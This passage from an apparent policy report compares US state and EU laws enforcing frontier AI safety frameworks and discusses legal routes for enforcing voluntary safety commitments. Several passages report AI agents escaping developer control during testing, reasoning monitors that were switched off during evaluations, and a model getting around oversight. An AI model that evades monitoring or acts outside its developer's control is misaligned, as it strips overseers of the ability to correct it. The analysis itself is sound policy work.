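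SB 53 gives no agency a general power to prescribe the contents of a framework, so California has few ways to make a company write a specific one. The Attorney General could sue a company whose framework did not describe its approach at all, but a merely vague framework would be harder to challenge.

Singer and colleagues call the law a critical first step. They want California to build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. One author has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another Anthropic.

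### What New York and Illinois added

New York and Illinois each took up a requirement that California had dropped. New York asks for detail, and Illinois requires audits.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, bringing the law closer to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

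The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* keeps California's ten subjects but requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles them. It also shortens the incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours. Its most useful addition may be a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The office can write rules to implement the law and may consider requiring more reports or having companies send it their frameworks, so it can ask for better information without new legislation. Large developers pay for the office's work. They must also file a statement identifying themselves and their larger owners before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, though the fine for failing to file is only $1,000 a day.

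Illinois went further on verification by requiring large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on July 6, 2026, and it is the first state law with this requirement, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law, explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

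That is much better for the public than the White House Accord, which lets a company keep a bad audit private. Illinois also has rules to keep the auditor independent. The company pays the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The law does not define "financial interest." An ordinary fee presumably doesn't count, but it is unclear whether a relationship like Anthropic's with Accenture would.

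*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that auditors will confirm whether companies comply with their own standards. A company with weak standards can therefore pass the audit, a limit the audit shares with the rest of the mechanism. The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin only on January 1, 2028.

Lawyers describe the laws' combined effect differently. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork of state laws, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws are similar enough to form a national standard in practice, since developers offer their models in all three states. The laws' texts support the second view for frameworks, because the ten subjects a framework must cover are nearly identical. A company that writes one framework detailed enough for New York should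 be able to use it in all three states.

### How Europe's law differs

The EU's AI Act starts from a duty to control risk rather than to publish a framework. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* lists systemic risks such as weapons, loss of control and cyberattacks, along with two that the American laws leave out, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. As passed, the Act presumed that a model posed systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure.

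Companies can show that they meet this duty by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories must give the European Commission's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has not signed. Meta still has to obey the Act but must prove its compliance another way.

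The Code is more specific than the American laws about how a company should organise itself. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that each framework must assign four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and providing assurance that the system works. The company must also give those people enough money, staff, information and computing power. Assurance is roughly the work of internal auditors, and judging by SaferAI's grades, most companies had not voluntarily promised it.

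The larger difference is that a company with a weak framework can comply with California law by following that framework to the letter, but would still break European law if it had not dealt with a systemic risk. The EU's AI Office does not have to accept the company's standard, but it would have to show that the safeguards were inadequate, which is hard when experts disagree about what is adequate.

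The EU also has stronger enforcement tools. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three escalating powers, starting with demands for documents. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can also get access to a model to evaluate it, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*.

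| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have a framework? | Developers of a model trained with over 10²⁶ operations, with revenue above $500 million | The same | The same | Developers of models with systemic risks that sign the Code |
| When must they report a serious incident? | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
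| Does the law require a yearly audit of compliance? | No | No | Yes | No |
| When does it apply? | From January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2027, but frameworks and audits from 2028 | From August 2, 2025, with enforcement a year later |
| Who enforces it? | Attorney General | Attorney General, with the new office handling filings | Attorney General, with a state agency handling filings | European Commission, through its AI Office |
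| What is the maximum penalty? | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

### The position in December 2026

Of the three American laws, only California's SB 53 has taken effect, and a public dispute over what would breach it arose within its first months. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as a high cybersecurity risk. The group argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for safeguards to keep such a model from acting against its developer's wishes, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if the model could also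 work independently for long periods. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it had complied with the law.

Each side could point to OpenAI's own text, and only the Attorney General can ask a court to decide between them. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that it was legally unclear what would count as violating a framework under SB 53. A company can later benefit from its own ambiguous wording, even if it did not intend to.

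Outsiders will struggle to tell how actively California is enforcing the law. Incident reports, summaries of internal risks and employee complaints are all exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General must begin publishing yearly summaries in January 2027, but these will be anonymous and combine cases.

European enforcement is easier to follow. The European Commission says its AI Office spent the year before August 2026 in technical discussions with developers about how to improve their practices. The office's formal powers began on August 2, and it first used them later that month to request information from developers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*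 gives August 29.

Some of the requests concerned model security, outside evaluations, and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. Other requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

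A request for information comes before formal proceedings and does not mean the Commission suspects a breach. But the Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer, and the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the answers are inadequate. SB 53 gives California's Attorney General no comparable power to examine models.

### The reward for writing less

A law that requires companies to keep their own commitments gives them a reason to make weaker ones. Suppose two companies must describe how they use outside assessors. One promises to give independent specialists four weeks with every new model before its release. The other says it will consider outside testing where appropriate. Both may satisfy California's law, because both have described an approach. But only the first has made a promise it could break, for example by cutting the four weeks to two in response to a competitor's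 early launch.

In its conditions for any federal AI law, Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that developers' expertise should inform the rules, but argues that those who may benefit from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them.

The incentive is real, but its size is uncertain. The frameworks that SaferAI graded in 2025 were already vague before SB 53 took effect and companies could be fined for breaking their commitments. A fine of $1 million is also a weak reason for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars to strip down its framework. If the fine is too small to make companies keep their commitments, it should also be too small to discourage them from making any. The lawsuit itself is more likely to deter them, because it would bring bad publicity and might force a company to hand over internal documents.

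Some parts of the laws, however, discourage vague or empty frameworks. New York requires detail, which makes a vague framework easier to challenge. In Illinois, published audit reports will include an assessment of each company's internal controls, which could embarrass a company that has done little to support its framework. A company that wants to delete a strong promise must publish a justification, though this protects existing promises better than it encourages new ones.

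### Anthropic's two documents

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements, but kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as a separate document. Anthropic is therefore a good test case for whether legal liability leads companies to promise less.

Nathan Calvin, the AI policy advocate who questioned Amodei's record, objected that Anthropic was the first company to supplement its existing policy with a weaker alternative of this kind, and that the new document contained no binding provisions on internal deployment. According to thezvi, Amodei defended the document as necessary for flexibility.

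The omission of internal deployment matters because some of the most serious risks arise before a model's release. Two of the ten subjects in SB 53 mention internal use. A framework must describe how the company reviews risks before it uses a model extensively internally, and how it manages the risk that a model will get around oversight. If Calvin is right, Anthropic described its approach to these subjects without promising anything specific. The law appears to allow this, because it requires only a description.

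The RSP does contain specific promises, such as the 30-day deadline for publishing an analysis of a riskier model that only staff use. If Anthropic missed that deadline, it would have broken the RSP, but the Attorney General might not be able to act. That would depend on whether the RSP also counts as a "frontier AI framework". The legal definition, which covers documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, seems broad enough to include it. Anthropic could argue that it had published a different document as its framework, and a court would have to decide.

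It is reasonable to argue that a company's own policy should stay separate from its legal duties. Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy repeatedly in 2026, partly to correct wording that did not work. If Anthropic were legally liable for every sentence, its lawyers would have good reason to make the policy vaguer, and its staff might put off useful corrections. An unenforceable policy can be more ambitious than an enforceable one, and employees, evaluators and journalists can still hold the company to it.

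But the arrangement also lets Anthropic take public credit for its stronger promises while accepting legal responsibility for weaker ones. A binding rule is supposed to limit a company's flexibility. Readers may also assume that California's law enforces the RSP, but it mainly enforces a document few of them have heard of.

SB 53 can still apply to what Anthropic says about its RSP, because the law forbids materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear. If Anthropic claimed to have followed an RSP procedure for managing such a risk when it had not, it could be liable for the claim even if it was not liable for skipping the procedure.

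### Fines and the price of delay

If a new model would bring in $10 billion a year, each day of delay costs about $27 million in revenue. California's maximum fine for one violation is less than an hour of that revenue, and the $3 million that New York and Illinois can seek for a repeat violation is less than three hours of it. Fines of this size hardly matter next to the $500 million cost of the delay in the earlier example.

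These figures overstate the loss somewhat, because revenue is not profit and some customers will wait. But a company that delays can also lose its lead. Amodei says that Anthropic had powerful Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had better safeguards against cyberattacks. He thinks the company probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months as a result. Any fine under the state laws would be much smaller than that loss.

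The total could be larger if a court counted many violations, because SB 53 sets its maximum "per violation" without specifying how to count them. If a safeguard failed for eleven months, the Attorney General might count one violation, one per model or one per month. Eleven monthly violations would still cost at most $11 million in California. Only a much finer count, such as one for every unprotected exchange, would produce a penalty large enough to worry a leading developer, and a court might well find that penalty disproportionate.

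The European maximum is much higher, at three percent of annual turnover, or about eleven days of revenue. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, which is comparable to the cost of a short delay. The fixed maximum of €15 million matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. However, companies will expect the Commission to reserve maximum fines for the worst cases.

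### What else might make companies comply

An order can be more effective than a fine, which a company can treat as a cost of launching early. If the Commission makes the company reduce a risk or keeps its model off the European market, the company loses the launch. The state laws do not give regulators a comparable power over dangerous models, though New York and Illinois require companies to file a disclosure statement in order to operate.

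California's law also helps authorities detect violations by protecting employees who report them, which makes it stronger than its fines alone would. An employee responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents can report a breach of the law, including a breach of the company's framework, to the Attorney General. The company cannot prohibit this by contract or punish the employee for it. If it retaliates, the employee can sue, and once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. These protections fill a gap in the RSP, which does not promise to release staff from confidentiality, but they cover reports to authorities and managers, not to journalists.

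Large developers must also offer an internal channel for anonymous reports and give each person who uses it monthly updates. The European Commission has opened one tool for whistleblowers and another for complaints about breaches of the AI Act. It also has a channel for businesses that build products on other companies' models, because these businesses may notice a change in a model's safeguards before officials do.

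From 2028, annual audits in Illinois should further raise the chance of catching violations, because auditors will examine each company whether or not anyone has complained. Until then, the American laws will work best on companies that fear an embarrassing lawsuit or already intend to follow their frameworks.

The politicians who wrote these laws do not think the laws are enough. On September 3, 2026, five lead sponsors from California, New York and Illinois called on AI companies to agree on limits to the pace of development that outsiders could verify. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) wrote that AI progress would probably outrun government action and that a coordinated slowdown was likely the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The agreement would be voluntary, as the companies' earlier promises were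 before the sponsors turned them into law, but the sponsors did not want it to replace legislation.

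## Can a voluntary promise be enforced without an AI law?

OpenAI, like Anthropic, keeps its stronger promises outside the document it wrote for regulators. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California and EU law, alongside its existing Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026), by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, calls the new document a watered-down version of the old one. The new framework omits the promise to stop developing a model that reaches a Critical threshold. It also states only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders, whereas the Preparedness Framework provides for outside testing. Anyone who wanted to enforce the omitted promises might have to rely on laws not written for AI.

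Four kinds of law could apply. No court is known to have enforced a scaling commitment under any of them, so the closest examples are unfinished cases and cases from other industries.

| Route | Who can sue? | What must they prove? | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and, in many states, customers | A statement likely to mislead a reasonable consumer | Eleven states' suits against OpenAI, all undecided |
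| Securities law | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission | A false or misleading statement that matters to investors, who must also show a loss | Massey Energy, a mining company, settled |
| Corporate form | Large shareholders, or an attorney general if a nonprofit is involved | That directors ignored the company's public purpose or broke an agreement about it | OpenAI's 2025 agreements, with no known enforcement |
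| Contract | The parties to the contract | That the company broke a term | Aerojet Rocketdyne, a defence contractor, settled |

### Consumer protection

Florida's Supreme Court held in 2003 that a business practice is deceptive if it is "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances", to the consumer's detriment. Under such a test, a state does not have to find a customer who read a safety promise and relied on it. But the promise must be specific enough for a reasonable customer to rely on, and general claims to care about safety usually are not.

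Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026, the first state to do so. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) cites two safety promises as evidence. OpenAI had pledged 20% of its computing power to a team working on how to control superhuman AI, but Florida alleges the team received 1% or 2%. The state also alleges that OpenAI evaluated its GPT-4o model for one week, although OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for extensive testing of high-risk systems. The maximum penalty is $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation is wilful if the company should have known its conduct was deceptive.

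The computing pledge contains a number, so it is easier to check than most safety promises. However, OpenAI's 2023 announcement covered only 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. OpenAI could argue that a low share in the first year broke no promise, though it disbanded the team before that year ended. Florida would also have to connect the pledge to consumers, and probably few people chose ChatGPT because of it.

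Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) notes that each filed in its own state court, so the courts may reach different conclusions. The suits mainly concern harm to children and other vulnerable users. The states also allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*. The states are seeking penalties and orders against misleading safety claims, Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports. OpenAI replied that it had introduced protections for young users and would keep improving them. Texas has brought a similar suit.

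California's suit, filed on November 16, comes closest to involving a scaling commitment because it concerns models that OpenAI was still developing and testing. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company assured the public that its experimental tests ran under strict controls and constant oversight, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI has also acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' reasoning were not running during the evaluations behind the Hugging Face attack.

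If OpenAI described its testing as Bonta alleges, this is probably the state's strongest claim, because a court could compare the description with the company's own account of events. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* reports OpenAI's response that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

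Bonta brought the claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which is decades older than SB 53. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. It could be much higher if the court counted misleading communications instead. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh. The penalty was $1,250 per violation, and the total was so large because the company had distributed so many brochures and other materials.

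Factual statements in a safety framework might count as commercial speech, even if the company argues that the framework is a policy document and not an advertisement. Nike tried a similar defence when a Californian sued over its public statements about working conditions in the factories that made its shoes. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court held that a company's factual statements about its own operations can count as commercial speech, even when made in a public debate. The parties settled before any court decided whether Nike's statements were false.

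### The FTC and the White House Accord

The Cato Institute argues in its analysis of the White House Accord that, although signing is voluntary, publishing the commitments could allow the FTC to punish companies that break them. The FTC has not brought a case to test this legal opinion.

The theory has a good precedent in privacy law. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises to users, and the company accepted an order governing its future conduct. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle allegations that it had violated the order. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, so its first case usually produces an order, and only breaches of that order lead to large penalties. Getting from the first order to the penalty took almost eight years with Facebook, whereas leading AI developers replace their models within months.

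The Accord's wording also makes some promises hard to enforce. The FTC could point to a specific broken promise if a signatory had no outside auditor by the agreed date, but it would find it much harder to prove that a company's internal controls were not "robust", because the Accord sets no standard for them. The Cato Institute asks who would decide this, and whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action. It also worries that unclear limits give the administration wide freedom to punish companies it dislikes, possibly through tools such as export controls instead of the courts.

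### Securities law

A company that sells shares to the public must not mislead investors about anything a reasonable investor would consider important. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares issued under a misleading prospectus can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. For later statements, such as a blog post or a speech, investors usually must show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that the falsehood caused their loss. The Securities and Exchange Commission can also sue, without proving that anyone lost money.

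The closest example comes from coal mining. An explosion at a Massey Energy mine in West Virginia killed 29 people in 2010, and shareholders alleged that the company had misrepresented its safety record, including its published injury rates. A federal judge let the case proceed in 2012, and it later settled for $265 million. Investors can check an injury rate against the company's records, just as they could check an AI company's claim that it ran a capability evaluation on every model.

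In its 2026 prospectus, Anthropic warns that its safety measures may make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, Hürriyet Daily News reports. This warning makes it harder for investors to complain later that they weren't told about the risk. It therefore gives Anthropic more freedom to keep its safety promises, but doesn't oblige the company to keep them.

Such cautionary wording also limits investors' claims when a forecast turns out to be wrong. If a company writes that it expects its safeguards to contain its next model but describes specific ways they might fail, investors who sue over such a failure will probably lose, because the company warned them. Congress created a special protection for forward-looking statements in 1995 but excluded initial public offerings. Courts nevertheless apply a similar principle to a prospectus if its warnings are specific enough.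 The US Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion is not false merely because events disprove it, but a company can still mislead investors by leaving out facts that undermine the opinion.

Warnings do not protect a company that describes a problem as hypothetical when it has already happened. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed shareholders to pursue such a claim against Facebook. The company had warned that misuse of its users' data could harm its business, and the shareholders alleged that it already knew of the misuse at the time. The court did not decide whether Facebook had committed fraud.

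Anthropic corrected a warning of this kind while drafting its prospectus by disclosing that it had already once failed to notice in time that its research had accelerated. The filings do not include the company's reason for the change, but a careful securities lawyer would have advised it.

Shareholders' losses can be far larger than the fines in state AI laws. A 2% fall in the shares of a company worth $1 trillion, roughly Anthropic's reported value, would cost shareholders $20 billion, although only some of them could sue. But securities law protects investors, not everyone a dangerous model might harm. If a company secretly skipped a promised test, launched early and made more money, its shareholders would have no loss to recover unless the truth came out and the share price fell.

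OpenAI has put off its own stock market listing until 2027. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* observed that the company will have to disclose Florida's lawsuit when it files a prospectus, and the same applies to the other states' lawsuits. The alleged gap between OpenAI's promises and its conduct will then matter under securities law as well.

### What a public benefit corporation owes

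OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires directors of such corporations to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the corporation's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's public benefit is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI", according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

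The public cannot sue to enforce this duty. Under the statute, only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company can sue. If the company is listed, they need either 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. If Anthropic were worth $1 trillion, a listing would therefore lower the threshold from $20 billion to $2 million. A suit would still be hard to win, because directors satisfy the duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgment could approve it. A decision to release a risky model to stay competitive might well meet that test.

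OpenAI accepted stricter terms when it restructured in October 2025, because a nonprofit controlled it and attorneys general supervise nonprofits. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who for OpenAI are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware and California both obtained commitments before agreeing not to oppose the restructuring.

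The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the for-profit company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI must give the Attorney General advance notice of any material change to the committee's powers. A San Francisco court will resolve disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

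This goes well beyond an ordinary safety framework, which the company can rewrite. The committee has also used its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's case against Sam Altman that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance.

Even so, the central rule would be hard to enforce. California would have to prove that directors had considered profits in making a safety decision, and directors could usually give another reason. The rule also applies to directors and committee members, but the decisions that preceded the Hugging Face attack seem to have come mostly from staff. In June, OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required".

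Some of OpenAI's other duties are much easier to check. The company had a year to appoint a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board, and Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that it had not done so. The group also found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff. Critics quoted in CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) had warned that the for-profit company could make the decisions despite the nonprofit's formal control. California's November suit makes two claims, and neither is for breach of the agreement.

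### Contracts with customers and governments

A customer can make a developer's safety framework binding by writing it into their contract. A bank buying access to a model might require the developer to follow the version of its framework dated July 8, 2026, tell the bank about any change within ten days, and provide an outside assessor's report each year. The bank might also reserve the right to cancel and get a refund if the developer broke these terms. The date matters because a promise to follow "our current framework" would let the developer change its duties by amending the document.

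To win, the bank would have to prove that the developer broke a term. If the bank wanted compensation, it would also have to prove that it lost money as a result. Outsiders could not usually sue, even if the breach endangered them. A large customer could negotiate such terms, while someone with a $20 subscription would have to accept the developer's standard ones.

When the federal government is the buyer, it can also use the False Claims Act. A contractor that knowingly makes false claims for payment can owe three times the government's losses plus penalties, and a whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf. Aerojet Rocketdyne agreed to pay $9 million in 2022 after a former employee alleged that it had misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity requirements in federal contracts. An AI developer could face the same kind of claim if a federal contract required it to follow its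 own framework, but no such case is publicly known.

An influential government buyer can use a contract to weaken a developer's safety rules as well as to enforce them. In February 2026 the Defense Department threatened to cancel Anthropic's $200 million contract unless the company removed restrictions on military uses of Claude.

### "We will" and "we aim to"

Small differences in wording affect what a plaintiff has to prove. Suppose a company describes its use of outside testers in one of four ways and then releases a model without any outside testing.

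| Wording | What the plaintiff would have to show |
|---|---|
| "Outside specialists test every model before release" | That one model went untested |
| "Outside specialists will test every model before release" | In a contract case, that one model went untested. In a deception case, also that the promise was misleading when the company made or repeated it |
| "We aim to have outside specialists test every model" | That the company had no such aim |
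| "We may ask outside specialists to test our models" | Very little could make this statement false |

A promise worded "we aim to" is harder to enforce than one worded "we will." Outsiders can find out whether a company took an action, but a plaintiff needs emails, minutes or witnesses to show what the company's leaders intended. A company that tried and failed, or changed its mind for an honest reason, has not lied. The signatories of the Accord chose the weaker wording for their promise about board committees.

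### False statements and unsafe decisions

Judges and juries have long experience comparing what a company said with what it did. But to decide whether a company was wrong to release a model, they would need a standard for acceptable risk, and experts have not agreed on one. Company law also gives directors wide discretion over business decisions. A contract can set this standard, but only if the buyer insists on it.

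Some older laws do apply to unsafe conduct. The FTC can act against unfair practices as well as deceptive ones, and in 2015 a federal appeals court let it sue the hotel chain Wyndham for protecting customers' data so poorly that hackers broke in three times. Florida has added negligence claims to its suit. These laws usually require harm that has occurred or is likely, which is easier to show for stolen payment cards than for a catastrophe that has never happened.

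California's second claim is that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, a wrong that affects a whole community. The state argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of this testing. If a court agreed, it could order OpenAI to change its practices even if the company had never made a false statement. Such an order could resemble a scaling commitment, except that OpenAI could not amend it.

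Arkansas has gone further by asking a court to restrict OpenAI's advanced AI testing and its development of self-improving models until more safeguards are in place, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*. This request is close to the promise to pause that Anthropic dropped in February. No court has yet ruled on either state's request, and a judge who granted one would have to decide which safeguards were enough for OpenAI to continue.

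## Do voluntary commitments lead to regulation or replace it?

Congress has never set a safety standard for advanced AI, so judges may have to decide which safeguards are enough. Supporters have argued since 2023 that scaling commitments bring such a standard closer because legislators can copy what companies have already tried. Critics reply that politicians can use the commitments as a reason not to regulate companies.

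### The case that commitments prepare the way

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the idea of responsible scaling commitments, never thought they would be enough. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he doubted that every developer would adopt them or that anyone would oversee them adequately, and wrote that the public should demand more safety than companies were likely to volunteer. He supported them because he expected them to make regulation easier by showing officials what companies were already doing, building up the procedures and experience that rules depend on, and making serious precautions seem legitimate. He would have had significant reservations if he had expected them to make regulation harder. In 2023, METR also did not think that voluntary commitments would be enough.

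In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) suggests treating early commitments like the rough first version of a software product, to avoid regulating too early or too late. A company tries one, finds out what doesn't work and releases a better one. He thinks critics should worry less about how vague the first versions are and more about how often companies revise them and whether they eventually settle the open questions.

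In October 2024, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act within 18 months. It called for simple laws that would require companies to publish their safety policies and test results and give them a reason to make those policies effective. Anthropic acknowledged that transparency would not be enough, because a company could publish a very weak policy.

Voluntary practices can also gain legal force without new legislation. In a negligence case, a court asks whether a company took reasonable care, and it often looks at what similar companies do. If nearly every developer tests its models for help with biological weapons, someone harmed by an untested model can cite that practice, even if the model's developer never promised any testing. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* makes this argument and adds that airlines adopted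 safety standards through their industry associations before governments turned them into rules.

### The case that commitments take the place of law

In *Voluntary commitments insufficient to end race to godlike AI* (2023), the policy researcher Akash Wasil thought governments should manage catastrophic risks, as they do with nuclear plants, though he had no objection in principle to companies making promises. He also predicted that the companies' policies would fail to meet their own aims, because they relied on tests that did not exist and companies would break them under competitive pressure. He preferred a global cap on computing power, or a licensing agency that could prohibit a model until its developer had shown it was safe enough.

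Both predictions have held up well. Anthropic's models saturated its best tests of research ability, and the company dropped its promise to stop, partly because its rivals might not stop. But this shows only that the commitments were weak, which Christiano also expected. Critics still need to show that weak commitments make laws less likely.

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), by the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, explains how voluntary commitments can replace regulation. Campaigning for a law takes money and effort, so companies can prevent one by volunteering just enough that a campaign is no longer worthwhile. Suppose a strict law would be worth 10 points to the public and a campaign would cost 4. If companies volunteer measures worth 7, the law would add only 3 points, so people have no reason to campaign for it.

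The public ends up slightly better off, with 7 points instead of the 6 it would have had after paying for a campaign. But if people believe the measures are worth 7 when they are actually worth 2, the public gives up a campaign that would have left it 4 points better off.

In experiments reported in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz found that voters, activists and government officials were less inclined to seek strict regulation after learning about companies' relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. AI pledges should therefore have a weaker effect, because important developers have stayed out of each one.

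A commenter on Christiano's essay worried that if companies persuade governments to adopt the companies' own framework as law, the law may create a perception of safety without much actual safety.

### Evidence from other industries

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is the best-studied comparison. The industry's American trade association launched it in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt codes of safe practice, but in the early years the association did not require outside checks or punish members that fell short.

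*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. It used data on more than 3,000 factories, weighting each factory's emissions by toxicity and adjusting for its size. The companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in the same line of business, and they then improved more slowly than the companies that stayed out.

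Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later found more mixed results using data up to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the programme. But in a companion study they found that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of more than two-thirds. A likely reason is that an accident can wreck a company's own plant, while steady pollution mostly harms other people.

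AI frameworks deal mainly with catastrophes, so the accident result is the closer comparison, and it favours voluntary programmes. However, chemical engineers already understood much about why plants explode, while AI developers are still working out what to guard against. Researchers could measure pollution because a 1986 law required factories to report their emissions, but outsiders have no comparable data on AI companies. Responsible Care also did not prevent regulation, as Congress ordered new federal rules on chemical accidents in 1990.

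In 1998, European carmakers agreed to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars from about 186 grams per kilometre in 1995 to 140 by 2008. They did so under an explicit warning from the European Commission that it would propose a law if they failed. They achieved roughly 70% of the promised cut, with an average of about 154 grams in 2008. The EU passed a binding limit of 130 grams in 2009, with fines for exceeding it, and by 2015 the average was about 120.

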